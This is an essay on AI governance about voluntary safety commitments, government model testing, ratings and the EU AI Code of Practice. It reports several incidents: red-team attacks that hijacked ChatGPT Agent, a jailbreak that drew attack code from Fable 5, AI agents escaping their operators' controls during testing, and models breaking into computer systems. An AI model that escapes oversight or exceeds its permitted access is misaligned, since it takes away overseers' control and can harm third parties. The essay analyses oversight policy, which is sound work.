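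The evidence for Seoul's influence is much stronger for the companies that published later. Five of them published within ten days of one another in early February 2025, right at the deadline, and it is hard to think of another reason for the timing. No law yet required a policy. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect that August, and California passed its disclosure law in September. Some companies probably wanted to be ready for these laws, but that would not explain why so many published at once in early February.

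However, publishing a policy takes little effort, and a company can write one that is easy to meet. A better test is whether a policy made a company do something expensive. Anthropic reports one example. Its policy required stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, before it released a model that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. To meet this requirement, it built classifiers, which are programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers, and it activated the safeguards in May 2025. It says some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers. This is the company's own account, but the safeguards are real and no law required them at the time. The requirement came from Anthropic's own 2023 policy rather than from the Seoul summit, so it is evidence for the value of published policies but not of the summit.

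### Google releases a model before its report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model and what it found. Google published the card about three weeks later. It described the March release as experimental, but the public could already use the model. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

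Google may well have completed its tests before the release, and the commitments did not require a report on the same day, so the breach was small. But the delay matters for coordination because, for those three weeks, rivals and customers could not tell from the public record whether Google had tested the model. A model gets much of its attention in the weeks after its release. In terms of Test or Rush, the chance of detecting a skipped test was therefore low when skipping it would have benefited the company most. A norm that required the card on or before release day would be easy to check and would add very little work for a company that had done its tests.

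### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 was a more serious retreat. The new version, RSP 3.0, replaces the general promise to pause with an appendix that sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
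| All competitors with such models can show strong safety measures | Match or exceed those measures, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table does not cover the case where a close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic makes no commitment to delay in that case, which is probably both the most likely and the most dangerous. The bar for the first two commitments is also very high. According to GovAI, a "highly capable" model is one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security or the balance of power. A model could help with a biological attack long before it reached that level.

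Besides the collective action problem, Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. The first is that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but those tests do not prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, which an ambiguous result cannot do.

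Another reason was that government policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth, whereas Anthropic had expected governments to act as the dangers became clearer. Some of the protections in the old policy may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states is not currently possible and will probably require help from national security agencies. The company could have written easier requirements and claimed to meet them, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

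GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to deceive itself into finding that no model had crossed a threshold, because declaring that one had would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Any norm has this problem if it attaches heavy consequences to a test result and lets the developer judge that result.

GovAI's researchers also set out the case against the change. With a public pledge to pause in place, releasing a dangerous model would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and an actual pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was real. A report that admits a high risk and then justifies the release will not have the same effect. Many companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's, so they may now feel free to weaken their own without adding anything in return. Anthropic could have kept more unconditional promises, such as a minimum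 budget for safety work. If only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation.

The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin was harsher, listing the revision among his reasons to doubt what kind of company Anthropic is, as thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin's list also included the company's draft of a federal law, which he thought would make it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including supporting California's disclosure law and delaying Mythos.

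GovAI's researchers moderately favour the new policy, partly because the old pledge was weaker than it looked. The pledge's first version already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The second widened this exception to any competitor about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. GovAI thinks it is better to admit such limits openly than to retain a promise the company would not honour.

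I find this mostly convincing when it comes to rivals. A pledge to pause matters most when a competitor is close behind, which is also when a company has the most to gain by breaking it, so OpenAI and Google had little reason to rely on Anthropic's. The public lost more, because under the old pledge journalists and employees could simply ask whether the protections were in place. Under the new policy they have to argue about whether Anthropic had a "significant lead".

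### When every promise depends on the others

The second commitment in Anthropic's table is the most interesting for a standards body. Anthropic will delay if necessary to match its competitors' safety measures, provided it has strong evidence that all of them can show such measures. If OpenAI and Google adopted the same clause, each of the three companies would need strong evidence about the other two before it had to delay. If nobody supplied that evidence, none would have to delay, despite their conditional promises, and they would be stuck in the worse equilibrium of Test or Rush.

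A body that examined each developer's safety case against a common standard could supply the evidence and bring all three clauses into force at once. It would need access to the companies' internal evidence and enough independence for rivals to trust its verdict, but no power to punish anyone. Anthropic similarly writes that third parties should ultimately govern all relevant developers, and that auditors or standards bodies could review safety arguments in the meantime.

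Mengesha proposes a public registry with a related purpose. Developers, cloud providers and government agencies would each file plans stating what they would do in a given scenario, such as a model copying itself out of a company's control. A public authority would compare the plans for gaps and conflicts. Because the plans would be public and in the same format, vague promises would stand out. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Somebody would still have to decide whether the trigger had been met, and Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that this is often the hardest part.

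Mengesha criticizes conditions that let a company lower its safeguards when a rival has weaker ones. Such conditions are transparent, but they can only loosen a policy. Anthropic's new commitments can at least tighten a policy as well as loosen it.

### What Anthropic did afterwards

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. In April 2026 it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in situations that the appendix does not cover, which keeps a pause possible but does not commit the company to one. RSP 3.0 required that all staff with regular clearance see the complete version of the company's risk reports. The July revision requires only that at least 200 employees see it, while the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of the information and its own growth, but the change reduces the number of people who could notice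 a misleading report.

Anthropic has kept some of its non-binding promises. Its RSP 3.0 introduced a public list of safety goals that the company explicitly does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, but it had described the goal as uncertain when setting it.

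In November 2026 Anthropic went further and postponed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks, which is substantial when leading US developers are often only a few months apart. The company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and he called for a law that would let regulators block training or release when the risks were unacceptable, which partly answers GovAI's complaint about regulation.

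Nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to delay a model, it delayed one anyway. Written commitments are evidently a poor guide to what a developer will do, since it may do either more or less than it promised. But the delay does less for coordination than a commitment would. OpenAI and Google could not have planned for it, and outsiders cannot confirm that Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so a reputation for caution may have been worth more to it than the six weeks it gave up.

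### Ratings and their effect

A bad public grade might embarrass a company that nobody can fine for breaking a promise. The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports the numerical scores behind the letter grades as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. eWeek cautions that these scores do not certify that any particular model performs safely, since they combine technical assessments with judgements about governance and transparency.

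Since the previous edition in December 2025, Meta has risen from sixth to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. OpenAI took the lead in the risk assessment category because it had widened its range of tests and worked with more outside testers. These are changes in what companies do, or at least in what they disclose, but nobody has shown that the index caused them. New laws and the companies' own incidents are equally plausible causes. A change of rank is also weak evidence by itself, since xAI's fall would have moved Meta up a place even if Meta had done nothing.

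Grades have hardly changed overall. Fortune (2025) reported that few grades in the December edition were above a C, and that every company got a D or an F for its plans to control AI more capable than humans. Only five of the eight companies in that edition answered the institute's survey, so the other three apparently saw little to lose by not answering.

The institute's reviewers thought that the retreat from promises to pause had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Yet the four companies that retreated took the top four places in the ratings. A ranking compares developers with one another, so it does little to discourage a retreat that they all make together.

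## Government testing institutes in the United States and Britain

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) can test developers' models directly, often before release, whereas the Future of Life Institute grades developers mainly on what they choose to publish. Both government institutes rely on agreements that developers are free to refuse.

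### How the institutes get access

UK AISI's access dates from the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where leading developers agreed to let governments test their next models. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Of the five American developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Meta is missing from these announcements.

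NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements under which CAISI can test models before and after release and do joint research with the developers. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities.

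Developers that let the government test their models benefit even if they don't act on the findings. Government testers may know about threats that a company's own staff aren't cleared to hear about, and the company can tell worried customers that the government has tested its model.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, conducted both before and after release, including some of models that were still unreleased. The announcement of this figure does not name the models or describe the results. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reports that the announcement page disappeared and that officials did not immediately explain why.

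The institutes can test a model without an agreement with its developer if anyone can download its weights. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A letter from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) quotes their finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. By then the model was already public or about to be, so the finding could warn users but do little to change the release.

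### One test from access to release

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes one round of testing in unusual detail. The product tested was ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse that May. OpenAI gave the testers access that customers do not get, including prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the model that do not refuse requests. The testers looked for ways to obtain forbidden answers, reported what worked, and tried again after OpenAI made changes. UK AISI eventually submitted more than a dozen reports, and OpenAI responded with engineering fixes and further training of its classifiers.

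CAISI had early access to study the product, then attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that OpenAI's engineers had at first thought nobody could exploit because other protections blocked them. CAISI got past those protections by also hijacking the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

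This is the developer's own account, but it gives specific examples of findings that changed safeguards. The changes were fairly easy to make. OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to fix a flaw that could expose its customers to criminals, much as chemical companies had to prevent explosions at their own plants. A finding that called for a two-month delay would better show whether voluntary testing can restrain a developer.

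After Anthropic released Fable 5, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the jailbreak led the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to supply working code for an attack. The discovery prompted the US Commerce Department to issue an export-control order. The order, dated 12 June 2026, barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models.

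Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company added new safeguards and that the government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June. Fable 5 was back on general sale by early July. In this case, an outside finding led Anthropic to change the safeguards on a model already on sale, but a compulsory order backed that finding. Anthropic concluded that the industry needs "a consistent way to assess and fix" jailbreaks, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A designated body could publish such a method without any power over releases.

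### Shared software and published methods

Developers' test results are hard to compare because small differences in method greatly affect them. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving a hacking task each time it tries. A developer that allows one attempt will report 20 per cent, while one that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

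UK AISI's main contribution to this problem is Inspect, a free software package that it released in May 2024. A test in Inspect consists of a set of tasks, instructions for running the model on them and a rule for scoring the answers. Another laboratory can run the same test file, see how many attempts it allows and check the result. In January 2026, METR switched from its own software to Inspect for measuring how long a task AI models can complete, although nobody could have required it to do so.

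Inspect spreads for much the same reason as the Basel capital ratio did. Each new user makes it more convenient for the next one, because testers can exchange tasks and compare scores. Developers who share tools can agree on how to measure a model, where their interests conflict least, but they can still disagree about what score makes a model too dangerous to release.

Published guidance can go further. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for public comment on a draft about uplift, the extra help a person gets from a model. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI.) OpenAI and Google DeepMind measure uplift against different baselines. If NIST settled on one baseline in the final text, their thresholds would be much easier to compare, and developers probably wouldn't much mind which one it chose.

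In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for when AI agents get around their operators' controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming that the agents are contained before they resume work and notifying the government. The guidance followed that summer's break-outs, so some of it may describe what developers had already begun doing. Still, a developer that restarted its agents before confirming containment would now be departing from published guidance that its staff and auditors could cite.

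### The framework for testing hacking abilities

The most ambitious American plan for pre-deployment testing gives the leading role to intelligence and security officials instead of CAISI. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified benchmark for models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. They had to consult NIST's director, among other officials.

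A developer that finishes a powerful model can ask whether it is a "covered frontier model", meaning one above a threshold of hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and general release would come later. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The order mentions operators of critical infrastructure, who could use early access to repair their own systems.

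The order contains no procedure for a model that does badly in the tests. It also rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day review window, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The administration then negotiated the details with the companies. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the talks covered benchmarks, timelines and who would get access at home and abroad. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework had been completed by the deadline, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives as 1 August. The official did not immediately explain how the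 government would report results or what it would measure (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

The next day officials went through the text with companies in Washington. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the administration did not plan to release the text and that uninvited companies did not know what it contained. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and no public version appears to have been released by early December.

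| Part of the system | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Benchmark and threshold | Cleared officials, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Text of the framework | Officials and participating companies |
| Criteria for trusted partners | No public version |
| NIST guidance on uplift and incidents | Everyone |

### Whether a secret norm can coordinate developers

The companies that attended the August meeting can at least coordinate with one another. They reviewed the framework together, so each can be fairly sure that the others know its terms, which is close to common knowledge. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies with access to the details. This shared knowledge doesn't help foreign governments or developers outside the group that might have been willing to follow the same rules.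 UK AISI, for example, cannot openly match its tests to a standard that the US government will not publish.

A developer can know the rule without knowing whether its rivals follow it, and secrecy makes this much harder to find out. Suppose American developers release ten models in a year. Five are above the threshold for review, but developers submit only four of them. If the threshold and the reviews are both secret, an outsider cannot tell which models needed review or which received it. If the government named the four reviewed models, the outsider still would not know which of the other six, if any, had needed review. The outsider could identify the developer that skipped its review only if the threshold were public too.

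Customers and insurers therefore cannot punish a developer for skipping the tests. In the version of Test or Rush where a lone rusher earns the most, two developers can sustain testing only if others are likely to notice a skipped test. Officials could partly solve this problem by privately telling each participant whether the others had submitted their models. The developers would have to agree to share that information and trust officials, who might prefer to report that everyone was cooperating.

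The Next Web objects that the secret benchmark, the undisclosed threshold and the 30-day window together amount to a gate that companies cannot evaluate or challenge. Developers can legally ignore the framework, but after the order against Fable 5, they might reasonably fear that refusing a review would lead to a compulsory one. If so, they may take part regardless of what they expect their rivals to do. The framework would then depend on the government's power over exports, and its success would not show that a voluntary norm can coordinate developers.

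### The case for withholding it

The government has good reasons to keep parts of the system secret. Publishing a detailed test of hacking ability could reveal which attacks the NSA considers most dangerous and how well American systems withstand them. A foreign intelligence service would also want to know how developers hand over unreleased models, where the government stores them and who can use them. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepts that some of the secrecy may be unavoidable.

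Published test questions also lose their value, because developers can train models on them, deliberately or by accident. Partly for this reason, the AI company Scale held back the data for DualChem, a chemistry test it developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* still gives the number of questions (600), the fields they cover and the results for roughly 30 models. The models were right about half the time on average, and the best scored about 67 per cent. They also answered most of the questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous.

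The security argument is therefore much stronger for the benchmark than for the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official replied that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". That is true, but it isn't a reason for secrecy. The government could publish how a developer requests a review, how long it takes and which models have completed one without revealing any test questions. Publishing the threshold is harder, though a general description like DualChem's might be enough.

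The main objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. As a compromise for the parts that must stay secret, the paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, could check the assessments. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The checks would take extra time, which matters if the whole window is 30 days, but an independent opinion would give other developers some reason to believe results they cannot see.

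### CAISI's money, leaders and independence

CAISI has an annual budget of $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It has also struggled to keep a director. The government removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has filled in since. By November the administration had renamed the institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

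These changes are possible because CAISI's role rests mainly on decisions by the commerce secretary and the White House, which can revise them at any time. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others think the connection could bring the institute more attention and money. Both could happen, but rival developers have less reason to trust a favorable test result if they suspect politicians can edit it.

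In June 2026 officials directed CAISI to stop publishing its evaluation reports. Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter that open results help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had warned businesses about weaknesses in Chinese models (Budd, 2026). He wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, with CAISI free to publish where possible. Khanna, a Democrat, made a similar complaint in August.

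The halt was not complete. The institutes published joint findings on Kimi K3 in July, and NIST has continued to issue guidance. CAISI can still tell developers how to test, but it publishes much less about its own test results. A new norm needs both guidance and published results, because a tester cannot build a reputation for accuracy if nobody sees what it finds.

The institutes' access is also fragile. In July 2026 Anthropic suspended external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities after discovering that the models had broken into computer systems during faulty tests. It described the halt in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The decision was a sensible precaution, since another faulty test might have harmed someone else, but it reduced outside scrutiny of hacking ability just when outsiders most wanted to know how dangerous the models were. A developer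 with something to hide could give the same reason for a halt, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was sincere.

Private testers' position is no more secure. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit those firms' access or stop using them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards authority, SAFA, which could make CAISI's role even less certain.

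### Compulsory testing without a veto

A law could protect CAISI's access by requiring developers to submit their most capable models for testing while leaving the decision to release with them. The closest bill in Congress comes from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) explains that their bill would create a compulsory evaluation programme in the Energy Department instead of CAISI. The version introduced in September 2025 would bar developers that refused to take part from deploying their models, but it did not set a pass mark.

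Compulsory testing would remove the choice central to Test or Rush, because no developer could gain a head start by skipping the tests. Developers would still have to decide what to do after a bad result. Suppose the tests reveal a flaw, and repairing it would take six weeks and lose the developer $60 million in sales. The developer would lose $100 million if it released the model unrepaired and customers learned of the flaw. Repairing the flaw first is the better choice only if customers are more than 60 per cent likely to learn of it. If the result is classified, that chance might be 10 per cent, so the developer would expect to lose only $10 million and would release the model unrepaired.

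A law requiring CAISI to publish a summary on release day would raise that chance to nearly 100 per cent. The duty to publish would therefore matter as much as the duty to test. The summary could describe the severity of a flaw and whether the developer had repaired it, without explaining how to exploit it.

Testing without binding enforcement works only when the people who learn about a danger can penalize the developer. A business will avoid a model that might leak its data, but it has much less reason to avoid one that could help a stranger make a biological weapon. A power to delay release would matter most in such cases. Without one, the government might discover a grave danger before release and have to rely on persuasion or use a law written for another purpose, as it did in the order against Fable 5. A narrow, temporary power to delay release, with published criteria and an appeal,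 would be more predictable for developers than such an order. Dario Amodei's call for regulators to be able to block dangerous models suggests that at least one developer would accept it.

The argument for starting without a veto is mostly practical. A developer that fears a ban has more reason to dispute every finding in court and to give testers only what the law requires. Under the present agreements, developers often give CAISI models without their safeguards, and it could lose some of that cooperation. A law that requires testing should therefore also specify what access testers get and provide funding. With $10 million a year, CAISI could handle many compulsory submissions only by delaying releases or testing superficially, and a superficial test might be worse than none if customers took it as approval.

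The president could also veto any such law. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate in November 2026. An AI bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so if every Democrat supported it, four Republican senators would be enough. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which would require 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks overcoming a filibuster is probably possible, but that overriding a veto would be hard without weakening the bill.

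Compulsory testing without a veto might attract more of those votes than a licensing system would. Congress could also start smaller, for example by writing CAISI's existing role into law, giving it a reliable budget and protecting its right to publish. Developers could still refuse to cooperate, but a new commerce secretary could not so easily stop the institute from publishing.

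## The EU Code of Practice and US state laws

Developers can legally ignore CAISI's testing guidance, but the European Union and several US states have attached legal duties to voluntary norms. A company may refuse to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, but it must still comply with the AI Act. California lets developers choose which safety standards to use, then requires them to follow what they publish.

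### How experts wrote the Code

The AI Act sets broad duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Article 53 generally requires them to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for the most advanced models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk". Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

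Legislators left details such as how much testing is enough out of the Act and assigned them to a code of practice. They also gave companies a reason to cooperate by letting the European Commission, the EU's executive, impose its own common rules if no adequate code was ready by August 2025.

A panel of 13 independent experts drafted the Code, according to the World Internet Conference (2025). They started in autumn 2024 and took comments on successive drafts from roughly 1,000 participants, including the developers. Jackson (2025) notes in *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* that the text was due on 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July. Despite this ten-week delay, the experts finished in less than ten months.

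The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53. The safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55, so it matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

### What the safety and security chapter requires

The safety chapter contains ten commitments. A signatory writes a framework for managing severe risks, much like the frontier safety policies that companies promised in Seoul, and gives it to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The signatory then examines each model for at least four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must define levels of risk in advance and may release the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

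Signatories must also use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or they searched early and could not find anyone suitable. The second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a company could use it to avoid outside evaluation by offering poor pay or access.

Signatories normally send the AI Office a report on the model by the day of release. In some cases they may send a short version first and the full report up to 15 business days later, about as long as Google took to publish its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

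Each company still chooses its own risk levels, so OpenAI and Google can keep measuring biological risk against different baselines. But a regulator now sees both companies' reasoning and can ask why it differs. Competitors mostly cannot see this reasoning, because the companies send their full reports to the AI Office and publish a summary at most. However, the signatories meet in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs, where they could learn how others apply the Code.

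### What a signature changes

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs and follows the Code gets less paperwork and more legal certainty than one that proves compliance in another way. Other companies can use different methods, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but they have to persuade the AI Office that their methods satisfy Articles 53 and 55.

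*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that companies also expected signing to bring less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act does require the Commission to consider commitments under a code when it sets a fine. A developer therefore has a reason to sign even if it expects its rivals to refuse, and the Seoul commitments offered no comparable incentive.

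The Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Cohere. Some small companies had left and others had joined. The nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index responded as follows.

| Response to the Code | Developers |
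|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai |

Google signed the Code but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI accepted that part of the Code promotes safety, but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an overreach. xAI must show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties by means other than the Code.

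Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews (2025) reported. The complaint about uncertainty is odd, since the Commission offers signatories more certainty than other companies. The complaint about scope is stronger. If the Code does go beyond the Act, a company that signs takes on extra work in exchange for an easier relationship with the regulator, and Meta may have valued that relationship less than its competitors did.

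### What the Commission has done with its powers

The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand technical documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

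The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information the same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some went to leading developers and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

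The silence of those 30 companies suggests that a legal duty does not guarantee compliance when nobody is enforcing it. But some may not have had to comply yet, because the Act gives companies two more years for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

In October the Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests concerned the summer's break-outs. The AI Office had found the documents the two companies shared voluntarily insufficient. A formal request is harder to dismiss because a company risks a fine if its answers are misleading, which also makes those answers more credible than the company's own blog post.

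Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people saying the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Commission had not fined either company. Both had signed the Code, so signing evidently does not prevent the Commission's scrutiny.

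Lawyers and politicians disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because the agents escaped during testing and not from a product on sale. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during a test, but would apply them once a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face.

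If the lawmakers are right, the Code's commitments on loss of control are little more than a pledge until a model goes on sale. That would leave a large gap, since a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it.

The AI Office is also small for its task. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office's enforcement powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), and the whole office has about 125. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US export-control orders, and that an official admitted this could happen again. Draft rules would give investigators more time by restarting the five-year limit on fines at each of six investigative steps, up to a total of ten years, according to Rijo's *EU draft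 lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026).

### What the threat of a fine adds

A fine can change a developer's choice even in the prisoner's dilemma version of Test or Rush. In that version, testing yields 4 if the rival tests and 0 if the rival rushes, while rushing yields 5 if the rival tests and 2 if the rival rushes. If a regulator fines any developer that rushes, whatever its rival does, the expected fine is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of receiving it.

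| Expected fine | Rushing yields if the rival tests | Rushing yields if the rival rushes | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | Rush, whatever the rival does |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | Test if the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to test |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | Test, whatever the rival does |

A very small fine has no effect here. A large one makes both developers test whether or not they trust each other, and the published norm only has to define what counts as testing. With a fine in between, both may test or both may rush, so a norm can decide the outcome by serving as a focal point that leads each to expect the other to test. Legal backing and a focal point therefore work best together when enforcement is real but uncertain.

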